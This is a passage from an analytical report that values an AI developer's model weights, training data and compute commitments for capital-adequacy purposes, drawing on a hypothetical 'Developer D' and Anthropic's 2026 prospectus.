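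When customers move to a newer Anthropic model, the firm keeps their revenue, but a buyer who owned only the old model's weights would lose it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from June, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs last longer. According to the note, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is built so deeply into customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures that they do not leave when a rival has a better model. If that is right, much of Anthropic's staying power comes from its product and customer relationships, and the weights lose value faster than the firm does.

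| Basis for the decline rate | d | Time for margin to halve | D's weights, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older models, with growth as it was over six months | 0.65 | 13 months | 80 |
| Benchmark lead with a 12-month half-life (PitchBook) | 0.69 | 12 months | 76 |
| D's managers | 0.90 | 9 months | 60 |
| Benchmark lead with a six-month half-life (PitchBook) | 1.39 | 6 months | 40 |
| Anthropic's older models, with growth at the September quarter's pace | 1.7 | 5 months | 33 |
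| D's less favourable case | 1.90 | 4 months | 30 |
| Anthropic's older models, with no growth | 3.2 | 3 months | 18 |

The managers' rate is defensible but towards the favourable end of the range. It is also an average over time, whereas a rival's release can shift customers within weeks. Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', though he says seasonal factors may also have contributed. Anthropic's existing models had not got worse, but they earned less than they might have because OpenAI's were better.

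Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can charge a premium. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on 3 December on the index published by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Moonshot had published the model's weights on 4 November, only 12 days after releasing it. Once an open-weight model is as good as D's, any company with chips can offer the same quality for little more than the cost of computing. If D's margin stayed at $60 billion a year until then and fell to zero afterwards, the weights would be worth about $29 billion with a lag of six months and about $57 billion with a lag of a year. D would probably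 keep some customers who value support and reliability, but they would be paying more for D's service than for its weights.

Competitors can also narrow the gap without the file through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can get those outputs by buying access like any other customer. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI developers training on Claude's answers. Such customers raise C while they are paying and raise d afterwards, so a valuer who took their revenue at face value would overstate C and understate d, and both errors would make the valuation too high. Grandhi reports that Anthropic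 cut them off in August.

D has to show customers the model's answers to sell them, so it can't fully prevent distillation without giving up its earnings. The weights would therefore lose value even with perfect security against theft.

### What would somebody pay?

The market approach is hard to apply to model weights because no frontier developer is known to have sold its weights on their own. The closest comparison is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company pays a startup for a licence to its technology and hires its leaders. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million in such a deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to Character.AI in August 2024 and about $2.4 billion to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, in July 2025.

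These prices don't reveal what the weights were worth. The licences were not exclusive, so the startups could go on using or licensing the technology, and the buyers wanted the people at least as much as the models. Press reports split the Inflection payment into about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. But the two companies chose those labels, and they had a reason to avoid calling the deal an acquisition, since an acquisition invites a merger review. Britain's competition authority decided later in 2024 that the hiring counted as a merger, but allowed it to stand. A valuer who used these deals as comparables would also have to scale up from startups with little revenue to a model that earns $60 billion a year.

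A buyer for D's weights would need enough chips and customers to use them, and most companies that have both are D's rivals, with models of their own. A rival would gain from the file only until its own next model matched it. If that would take three months, the most the file could earn it, using the managers' rates and assuming that it won every one of D's customers, is

$60 billion × (1 − e^(−1.00 × 0.25)) / 1.00 ≈ $13 billion

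In practice, the rival would pay less, because the new model would replace some of the money its existing model already earns. The $60 billion is therefore a value in use, and the exit price may be less than a quarter of it. As with the wing factory, D could lose far more than its victims could collect.

The law narrows the list of buyers further. Competition authorities could object to a leading developer buying another's best model. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign company's purchase of an American business, and the president can block it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

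A developer's governance rules can also prevent a sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) reports that a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust chooses a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, so its directors might turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds. That may be good for safety, but an exit price assumes a willing seller, so it is partly hypothetical for Anthropic.

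The merger of SpaceX and xAI in early 2026 did not produce a fair value for xAI's model weights. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the exchange of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share was not a price agreed between unrelated parties. Because of this common control, SpaceX also carried over xAI's assets at their old book values and presents the companies' past accounts as if they had already been combined.

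### Working back from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it the first frontier developer with a public share price. A valuer can start with the value of the whole firm, subtract the assets that are easy to value, and treat the remainder as the value of everything else, including the weights.

At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts every share that investors and staff have a right to receive. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

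Subtracting Anthropic's recorded net assets from its fully diluted value would overstate the value of its weights by more than $100 billion, because its convertible notes would be counted twice. At the end of June, Anthropic's books listed $108.6 billion of notes held by Amazon as a liability, Grandhi reports, but the fully diluted value already includes the shares that the notes convert into.

A simpler stand-in is cash minus ordinary debt. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It sold about 956 million of the offered shares itself for roughly $79 billion before fees, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*, and raised another $26 billion in a private placement. AP puts its debt at $6.2 billion, so cash minus debt is about $230 billion.

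| Anthropic, $ billion (rounded) | At the $83 offer price | At the $111.50 opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Fully diluted market value | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Cash and short-term investments, less debt | 230 | 230 |
| **Remainder** | **1,270** | **1,770** |

The sum leaves out equipment and smaller items, but these would probably not change the remainder much.

The remainder covers Anthropic's staff, customers, brand, computing contracts and future models. The future models may be the largest part. In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Investors who believe in that plan are paying mostly for weights that do not exist yet.

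The formula suggests that the current weights account for little of the total. Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter corresponds to about $68 billion a year. If it kept 66 cents of each dollar, as in the first half, C would be about $45 billion. The current weights would then be worth about $60 billion at a decline rate of 0.65 and about $14 billion at 3.2, or between 1% and 5% of the remainder at the offer price. The assumptions are crude, and the margin includes earnings that belong to other assets, but even if the true value were three times higher, the weights would account for less than a fifth of the remainder.

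The remainder is therefore at most an upper limit on the value of the current weights, and only if everything else in it is worth at least zero on balance. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity could turn out to be a burden, in which case investors would be valuing the rest of the firm at more than the remainder.

The share price is also a noisy starting point. The 980 million shares on offer were only about 5% of the fully diluted total, and most existing shareholders cannot sell for months. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds, which buy shares without judging their value, may take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, Khaleej Times reports. Morningstar estimated the fair value at $92 a share, well below the opening price. Between the pricing on Wednesday evening and the first trade on Thursday, the remainder rose by about $500 billion, although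 Anthropic's weights had not changed. If a regulator had counted the remainder as capital, Anthropic's capital would have risen by that amount overnight and could have fallen just as fast with the share price.

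## Training data

Training data accounts for the other $7 billion of the gap between Developer D's books and its managers' valuation. The books record the data at $1 billion, and the managers value it at $8 billion. D's current model has already learned from the training files, so it would keep working if D deleted them. The files matter to D only because they can help train later models, and to D's creditors only if somebody else would pay for them.

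### Who controls the data?

Malackowski, Carnick and Ngo argue in *AI as IP™ Framework* that training data can qualify as an asset under the international accounting standard IAS 38 if it is unique, well curated and regularly updated. The argument comes from a consultancy and works best for records that a company collects in its own business. A frontier developer gets its data from several sources and has different rights over each.

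| Kind of data | Does D control it? | May D transfer it? | Could D sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed collections | For the term of the licence | Usually only with the owner's consent | Rarely, since a buyer can go to the owner |
| Scraped text | It has the copies but not the copyright | At some legal risk | Only to a buyer willing to take on that risk |
| Users' conversations | Within its privacy promises | Only as far as those promises and privacy law allow | Probably only with the whole business |
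| Commissioned expert work | Yes, if the contracts assign the rights to D | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-generated data | Yes, as long as it stays secret | Yes, unless another company's terms forbid it | Cheaply, since buyers can generate their own |

Suppose the $1 billion on D's books is the unexpired part of licences that D paid for in advance. D would have contracts to prove its rights, but it could not sell the data without the publishers' consent. A licence can also put the weights at risk. One sample clause from Malackowski and colleagues gives the data's owner any model trained on it, unless the parties agree otherwise. A frontier developer's lawyers would presumably remove that clause, but a regulator should check, because it could take the weights, D's most valuable asset, out of D's capital.

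Anyone with a web crawler used to be able to scrape text, but publishers now restrict it more. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, changed its consumer news sites in May 2026 to refuse all bots except about 60 that it approves. Crawlers can ignore the refusal, which is only a request, but it makes an old copy of the web somewhat scarcer. The copy is no easier to sell, however, because even if copyright law lets D copy articles to train a model, selling them to another company is a different use and harder to defend.

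D's users' conversations may be its most distinctive data, because only D has them. But they are hard to sell in a crisis, because American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break the privacy policy under which the company collected it. Courts can also order D to share them. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers suing it a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

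Expert work, such as problems with worked solutions, is the easiest training data to sell. But the specialists a developer pays to write these problems can write similar ones for its rivals, and a problem loses its training value once models solve it reliably. Machine-generated data costs little more than the computing used to make it, and US copyright law may not protect it because the law covers only works with a human author.

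### What data adds to a model

An owner can sell the same data many times, so a licence fee is the price of one copy. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists a $50 million sale by the picture library Shutterstock to Apple and another to Amazon for between $25 million and $50 million. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* puts Shutterstock's reported income from five developers at more than $100 million. Because all five have licensed from Shutterstock, its data would not be scarce if one of them offered it to another.

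The value of a copy of a dataset also depends on what data the buyer already has. Suppose news archives A and B cover much the same events, and a developer's model scores 50 on a test without either archive, 60 with either one and 62 with both. Archive B then adds ten points for a developer with neither archive but only two for one that already has A.

The simplest way to measure a collection's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the scores. In this example, removing A or B alone lowers the score by two points, so the method credits them with four points in total, although together they add twelve. It undervalues any data that has a close substitute.

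The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the developer could have added the collections. If n is the number of collections, S a group of them that does not include i, |S| the number of collections in S, and U the test score after training, then the value of collection i is

φ(i) = the sum, over every S, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

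The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. Archive A comes first in half of the orders, adding ten points, and second in the other half, adding two. Its value is therefore

(10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

B's value is also 6, so the two add up to the right total. With 20 collections, however, there are 2²⁰ possible groups, and an exact answer would take more than a million training runs.

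Influence estimates avoid retraining. They use the trained model to predict how the error on a test question would change if one of its N training examples had been missing:

change in error ≈ (1/N) × g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Each g lists how the error on that item responds to a small change in each weight, and H describes how those responses change as the weights change. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found influence estimates fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deep ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the test question.

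*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang et al., 2024) tracked each example's effect on a small language model during training. Some passages in the Pile, an already curated text collection, made the model worse. A valuer who priced text by the gigabyte would have given those passages a positive value.

Even a perfect measure would give an answer in points, and converting points into money requires a forecast of how customers would respond. Archive B's two points would be worth about $5 billion if they kept D's margin at its current $60 billion a year for one extra month, and nothing if no customer noticed. D would earn any such money through the model, so the valuation of the weights may already include it.

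### What developers pay for licences

Licence deals at least have prices in dollars. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that a public relations firm compiled from reports in the Wall Street Journal, The Information and elsewhere, lists more than 40 deals but gives prices for only about a fifth of them.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | May 2024 | $250 million or more over five years |
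| News Corp to Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit to Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times to Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer to OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Financial Times to OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year |
| Times of India's publisher to OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year |
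| Indian Express Group to OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year |

Taking the top of each range, and exactly $250 million for the first deal, these come to $216 million a year.

Several of these prices cover more than training. News Corp's payment from OpenAI includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, so the cash portion is less than $250 million. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that the New York Times deal includes training but also lets Amazon use Times material in products such as Alexa. Some deals may not cover training at all. Digiday notes that the Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI covers summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT's answers and does not mention training.

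Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) predicts that courts will test data licensing deals as they test patent licences, asking whether the licence resembles the use in dispute, whether a bundled price can be treated as a price for training, and whether the parties signed to end a lawsuit. A valuer could apply the same tests. For example, the deal between the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo and OpenAI ended a lawsuit, so its undisclosed price may partly reflect the legal costs both sides avoided.

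The sellers are also unusual. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that the market consists mostly of high-profile news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can gather large amounts of content. The price the Wall Street Journal can get is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary web page is worth.

### Developer D's $8 billion

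D's managers valued its data by relief from royalty. They assume that D avoids $2.1 billion a year in licence fees, after tax, for five years, and discount it at 10%:

1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁵ = 3.791

$2.1 billion × 3.791 = $8.0 billion

At a 25% tax rate, the fees before tax would be $2.8 billion a year, 13 times the total of the eight reported deals. Quartz (2026) quotes an estimate that the world market for AI training datasets will be $4.44 billion in 2026. Such estimates are rough, but D would be avoiding fees equal to more than 60% of that market.

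The managers could fairly reply that publishers' articles are a small part of D's data, and that nobody publishes prices for users' conversations or for most expert work. But without those prices, the $2.1 billion is their own guess. If D avoided $216 million a year before tax instead, its data would be worth about $0.6 billion, less than its book value. The five-year life is just as open to question, and with a two-year life the managers' own fees would give $3.6 billion.

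Some of the $8 billion is probably also counted in the valuation of the weights, because the managers based that valuation on the model's margin without subtracting a fee for data. If the first year's fee is for data that the current model learned from, its present value of $1.9 billion is counted twice, and the data adds only $6.1 billion. The remaining $6.1 billion is a separate asset only if it relates to models that D has yet to train, in which case it would add nothing if D stopped training new models.

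### Recording data as an asset in China

Chinese finance ministry rules in force since January 2024 let companies record data as an intangible asset if they use it themselves, or as inventory if they hold it for sale, according to *企业数据资源相关会计处理暂行规定* (2025), an outline of the rules on the mind-mapping site 导图社区. In *中国企业数据资产入表情况跟踪报告*, a report for the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, 屠, 李 and colleagues found that 100 of the more than 5,000 companies listed in mainland China recorded data for 2024, worth a total of RMB 2.16 billion. For 2025, 郭 and 江 (2026) counted 134 companies and RMB 3.86 billion in *134家企业入表38.6亿元 数据资产化驶入快车道*.

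That is a little over half a billion dollars, or roughly half of what D alone has on its books. China Mobile accounted for RMB 1.1 billion of it. The closest case to D is the AI company iFlytek, whose RMB 315 million was mainly high-quality data bought to train models. Some entries are tiny. *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (王 and 田, 2026) describes a Beijing environmental company that recorded RMB 1.05 million for data on sewage treatment and water use.

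The sums are small partly because the finance ministry and three other government bodies confirmed in late 2025 that companies may value data only at cost. This keeps guesses like D's $2.1 billion off balance sheets, but lenders do not have to follow the rule. In 2024 the financial newspaper 证券日报 reported that a data company in Wenzhou had obtained RMB 3.78 million of credit based on a data product, nearly four times the product's recorded value. The data may have been worth far more than it cost, but in general it seems more likely that lenders are relying on the borrower. 郭 and 江 describe a bond-like security approved in February 2026 as the first backed by data alone, without support from other debts or the issuer's credit.

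By June 2026 regulators had suspended applications for securities backed by data because they feared that local governments' financing vehicles were using them to disguise debt, according to Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026). These vehicles, which are companies that borrow on behalf of local governments, were already keen users of the new rules. They made up 94 of the 330 unlisted organisations that 屠 and colleagues found recording data by March 2025. Caixin's *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026) describes one in Zhejiang province that planned to raise money on data from its parking lots, including traffic flows and payment records.

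The parking data may have been useful, but the company had a reason to record it as an asset either way. An AI developer short of capital would have the same reason if a regulator let it count data toward its capital at more than cost.

### Data as a debt

Data can also reduce a developer's capital. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books from the online libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that ruling to the pirated downloads, and Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

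The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies. Some authors wanted it to delete its models as well, but the judge held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

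The settlement's $3,000 per book covers claims over copying up to 25 August 2025 and gives no permission for future use, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the market price of a book for training. Authors can also still sue over what the models produce. Alsup had ruled that scanning purchased printed books was also fair use. At a guess of $30 a copy, buying all 482,460 books would have cost about $14 million, or 1% of the settlement.

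The settlement could have been much larger. The notice sent to authors gave the range of statutory damages as $200 to $150,000 a work. At the maximum, Developer D would have owed $72 billion, more than twice its book capital of $31 billion. An award that high was improbable, since courts have questioned whether such sums for large classes are constitutional, but a regulator setting a capital requirement has to consider improbable losses.

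If D reached the same settlement, its capital would fall by $1.5 billion as soon as it recorded the debt, even though it could pay in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists Anthropic's last instalment as $450 million, due in September 2027. Before a settlement, D's books might show no loss from the lawsuit, because American accounting rules require a company to record such a loss only when it is probable and the company can estimate it.

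The law on training without permission is still unsettled. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival search tool. The court found this was not fair use, partly because it harmed a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that where such a market exists, copying without a licence can count as taking a sale from the owner.

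Two California judges had rejected that reasoning in 2025. Baker Botts explains that Judge Vince Chhabria considered it circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to one, which is the question before the court. The objection is a good one, but the Third Circuit did not address it. The court also distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from models that write new text. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September to rule that training on news articles is fair use, and The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) had found no decision by 5 November.

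If other courts follow the Third Circuit, the licences that D signs will help the owners of text it did not license, because they are evidence of a market. D's own valuation could also be used against it. Relief from royalty assumes that D owes nobody a fee, which the lawsuits over scraped text dispute. If the owners won, the managers' $2.1 billion a year would be an estimate of what D should have been paying.

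Copyright owners can also face defendants that cannot pay damages. ROSS no longer operates, so Thomson Reuters may collect little even if it wins at trial. OpenAI could pay far more. USA Today Co. is asking it for $250 million over content from 19 publications, the same amount OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp over five years.

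## Compute commitments as assets and as debts

Developer D's computing contracts, at $40 billion a year for five years, total at least $200 billion. That is nearly four times the assets on its books, yet neither valuation of its capital includes the contracts. A compute commitment is valuable to D if capacity becomes more expensive elsewhere than under the contract, but a burden if capacity becomes cheaper or D no longer needs it.

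### What developers sign

Under a take-or-pay cloud deal, a developer buys computing as a service and guarantees a minimum level of spending. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference. If D promised to spend $40 billion in a year and used only $25 billion of capacity, it would owe the other $15 billion and get nothing for it.

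An equipment lease gives the developer particular machines for a fixed term, but the developer usually has to arrange the building separately. Anthropic is leasing chips this way in deals with the chip company Broadcom, for about $161 billion. Neither side can cancel the deals unless there is a default, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA about a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

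Other deals end on notice. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX in two clusters of data centres. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of suppliers' filings, gives the original terms as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to end the contract on 90 days' notice. At that price, Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion over the notice period, but SpaceX could receive many times as much if the contract ran to May 2029.

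A deal can also be conditional on the supplier raising money, completing a site or getting a regulator's approval. The developer owes nothing until that happens, but it can't count on the capacity either.

### What reaches the balance sheet

An accountant first has to decide whether a compute contract is a lease. Under both the American standard, ASC 842, and the international one, IFRS 16, a lease gives the customer control of a particular asset for a period of time. Renting a specific set of servers usually qualifies, but buying capacity from a cloud company that can run the work on any of its machines usually doesn't.

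Under both ASC 842 and IFRS 16, a company records a lease when the equipment becomes available to it, not when it signs. It lists the present value of the fixed payments as a debt and the right to use the equipment as an asset of about the same size. Both standards let companies leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. They differ mainly in how they report the cost in later years. ASC 842 keeps a category of "operating" leases with a level yearly cost, while IFRS 16 treats nearly all leases like purchases made with a loan.

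A commitment to buy services stays off the balance sheet. The company records the cost as it receives the service and discloses large minimum payments in the notes to its accounts.

| Contract | What the developer owes | What its balance sheet shows |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay cloud deal | The minimum, whether or not it uses the capacity | Usually only unpaid bills, with the minimum in the notes |
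| Equipment lease | Fixed payments for the whole term | A debt and a matching asset, from delivery |
| Deal cancellable on notice | Payments until the notice runs out | Usually only unpaid bills; if it is a lease, the period the developer is likely to stay |
| Conditional deal | Nothing until the supplier meets the conditions | Nothing until then |

Suppose all of D's contracts were leases already under way. At a discount rate of 10%, the payments have a present value of

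$40 billion × 3.791 = $151.6 billion

D's assets would rise from $51 billion to about $203 billion and its debts would rise by the same amount, so its capital would stay at $31 billion but fall from 61% of its assets to 15%. A regulator that set the requirement as a percentage of assets would treat D much more harshly for signing leases than for signing cloud deals, even if the payments were identical.

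International rules also require a company to record a debt when a contract becomes onerous, meaning that the unavoidable costs of meeting it exceed the benefits the company expects from it. Under IAS 37, the debt equals the cost of fulfilling the contract or the cost of getting out of it, whichever is smaller. American rules have no general equivalent, so a company using them would typically record the loss only as it made the payments, or when it permanently stopped using the capacity.

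The IAS 37 test compares a contract's cost with what the company expects to earn from it, not with the market price. If D could buy the same capacity elsewhere for $28 billion a year but still expected to earn more from using it than the $40 billion a year it had agreed to pay, the contract would not be onerous. D would record no loss, even though a rival that signed later would pay $12 billion a year less for the same capacity.

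### Deriving the value of a commitment

Let q be the capacity D receives each year, k the contract price per unit and mₜ the market price per unit in year t. Without the contract, D would pay mₜ × q for the capacity. With it, D pays k × q. The contract therefore saves D the difference, and its value is the present value of the savings:

value = the sum, over each year t, of (mₜ − k) × q ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

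If D's contract price equals today's market price and the market price then falls by 30% and stays there:

$28 billion − $40 billion = −$12 billion a year

−$12 billion × 3.791 = −$45.5 billion

This loss of $45.5 billion is more than D's book capital of $31 billion, so counting the contracts would leave D with capital of −$14.5 billion. A 30% rise would add $45.5 billion and bring its capital to $76.5 billion.

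The market price may keep changing. If it fell by 30% every year as better chips arrived, the contracts would be worth about −$89 billion. A supplier and a developer who both expect such a decline will agree on a lower price at the start, so a five-year contract should be cheaper per year than a one-year contract. A contract price below today's short-term price therefore does not necessarily make the contract an asset.

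The formula also assumes that the supplier delivers and that D can use everything it receives. Let sₜ be the chance that the supplier delivers in year t, and uₜ the share of the capacity that D can use or resell at the market price. If the supplier fails to deliver, D neither pays nor gains. If it delivers, D pays for all the capacity but benefits from only part of it:

value = the sum, over each year t, of sₜ × (uₜ × mₜ − k) × q ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

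With certain delivery, an unchanged market price and a fifth of the capacity idle, D would lose

$40 billion × 0.8 − $40 billion = −$8 billion a year

−$8 billion × 3.791 = −$30.3 billion

So D could lose almost all its book capital even if the market price did not fall. In the worst case, D can neither use nor resell any of the capacity and still owes the full $151.6 billion, nearly five times its book capital.

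These inputs tend to move together, usually against D. A slump in demand for AI would both lower the market price and leave D with idle capacity. A supplier has the most reason to delay or leave when the market price is well above the contract price, which is when the contract is worth the most to D. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice, as in the original SpaceX deal, the contract's value can't move far from zero, because the losing side will leave.

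A high discount rate can make a weak developer look stronger than it is. The same payments have a present value of $151.6 billion at 10% but $134 billion at 15%. If D discounted them at its own borrowing rate, its debts would look smaller as its risk of failure rose. Zvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%, so 10% is not unreasonable for a developer like D, but a regulator who wants to know what D has promised to pay should use a lower rate.

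A favourable contract is also harder for D to turn into money than an unfavourable one is for its supplier. D can realise the gain only by using the capacity or reselling it, and the supplier may have a right to refuse a resale. If the contract is unfavourable to D, the supplier can sue to enforce it. If D went bankrupt, American law would let it reject the contracts, but the suppliers could then claim damages of roughly what they lost by reselling the capacity for less.

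That would leave less for an accident's victims. D owes $50 billion under the judgment and $20 billion in loans, and its cash and chips bring in $50 billion. If the claims rank equally and the weights and data sell for nothing, victims collect about $36 billion. If the market price of compute has also fallen by 30%, suppliers' claims of about $45.5 billion raise total claims to $115.5 billion, and victims collect about $22 billion.

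### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public account of one developer's commitments. On 10 November 2026 the company reported purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule, from which yearly averages can be calculated.

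| Period | Due, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The largest named contracts come from the version of 2 November, as reported by the news site Infobae.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Until | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About 161 | Not given | Only on default |
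| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches |
| Nscale | 44.6 | 2033 | Not given |
| Lambda | 41.3 | 2034 | Not given |

These add up to about $644 billion. The remainder includes smaller and longer contracts. These probably include a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky data centre campus, starting in late 2027 or early 2028. Cape Fear Advisors found the lease in a filing by the supplier, TeraWulf.

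Of the $895.4 billion in total commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November, Infobae reports that $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The SpaceX contract probably accounts for more than half of the $213.8 billion. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76% of the total, was neither terminable nor conditional.

Most of even the firm part does not appear as debt. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* finds only about $320 billion in the prospectus's table of contractual obligations, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The larger total also includes contracts signed after the end of September, and probably leases on equipment that has not yet arrived. When the Broadcom leases start, the debt will be smaller than the headline figure. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing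 capacity* puts payments on five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If these are the Broadcom leases, the headline figure includes about $36 billion of interest, at a rate of about 9%.

Anthropic's commitments on 2 November were almost seven times its cash and short-term investments. The ratio is now about four, because its share sales in November raised those holdings to about $237 billion before fees.

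Revenue is the more important comparison because Anthropic expects to pay most of the bill from sales. At the current rate, sales are about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the next 12 months. Compute cost 58% of revenue in the September quarter, according to Observer. To pay $117 billion a year without exceeding that share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, about three times the current rate. The estimate is rough because Anthropic could cancel some contracts and will buy capacity beyond what it has contracted.

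### Why the published totals differ

In the weeks around the filing, newspapers put the total commitments at anywhere from $518 billion to more than $800 billion because they counted different contracts at different dates.

The $518 billion figure that Reuters published in September covers six partners in an earlier draft. CNA lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceX and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. Reuters reported that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the first four contracts' share of the total. The figure therefore includes the SpaceX deal at its maximum, even though Anthropic can largely cancel it.

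Some of the increase since then is new business. Between that draft and the November filing, the minimum for Google rose by about $10 billion, the minimum for Microsoft by $13.5 billion and the maximum for SpaceX by $36 billion. Other totals differ in what they include:

- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud deals, and up to $750 billion once chip leases are added.
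- UA.News, relaying Fortune, adds $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity to $417 billion of signed agreements, which gives $542 billion to $567 billion.
- Muppidi and Hirsch give up to $807 billion, a New York Times tally of the contracts in the public prospectus, including ones that Anthropic can cancel.

Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is the best one to use, but its actual payments could be lower or higher. The total includes contracts that Anthropic could leave, and it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that National Law Review describes as potential payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments.

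### OpenAI and the suppliers

OpenAI may have committed to spend more on compute than Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than 13 times its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Contracts announced or reported by then included about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. These figures are now a year old, and without a prospectus outsiders cannot check the terms or tell which payments are firm.

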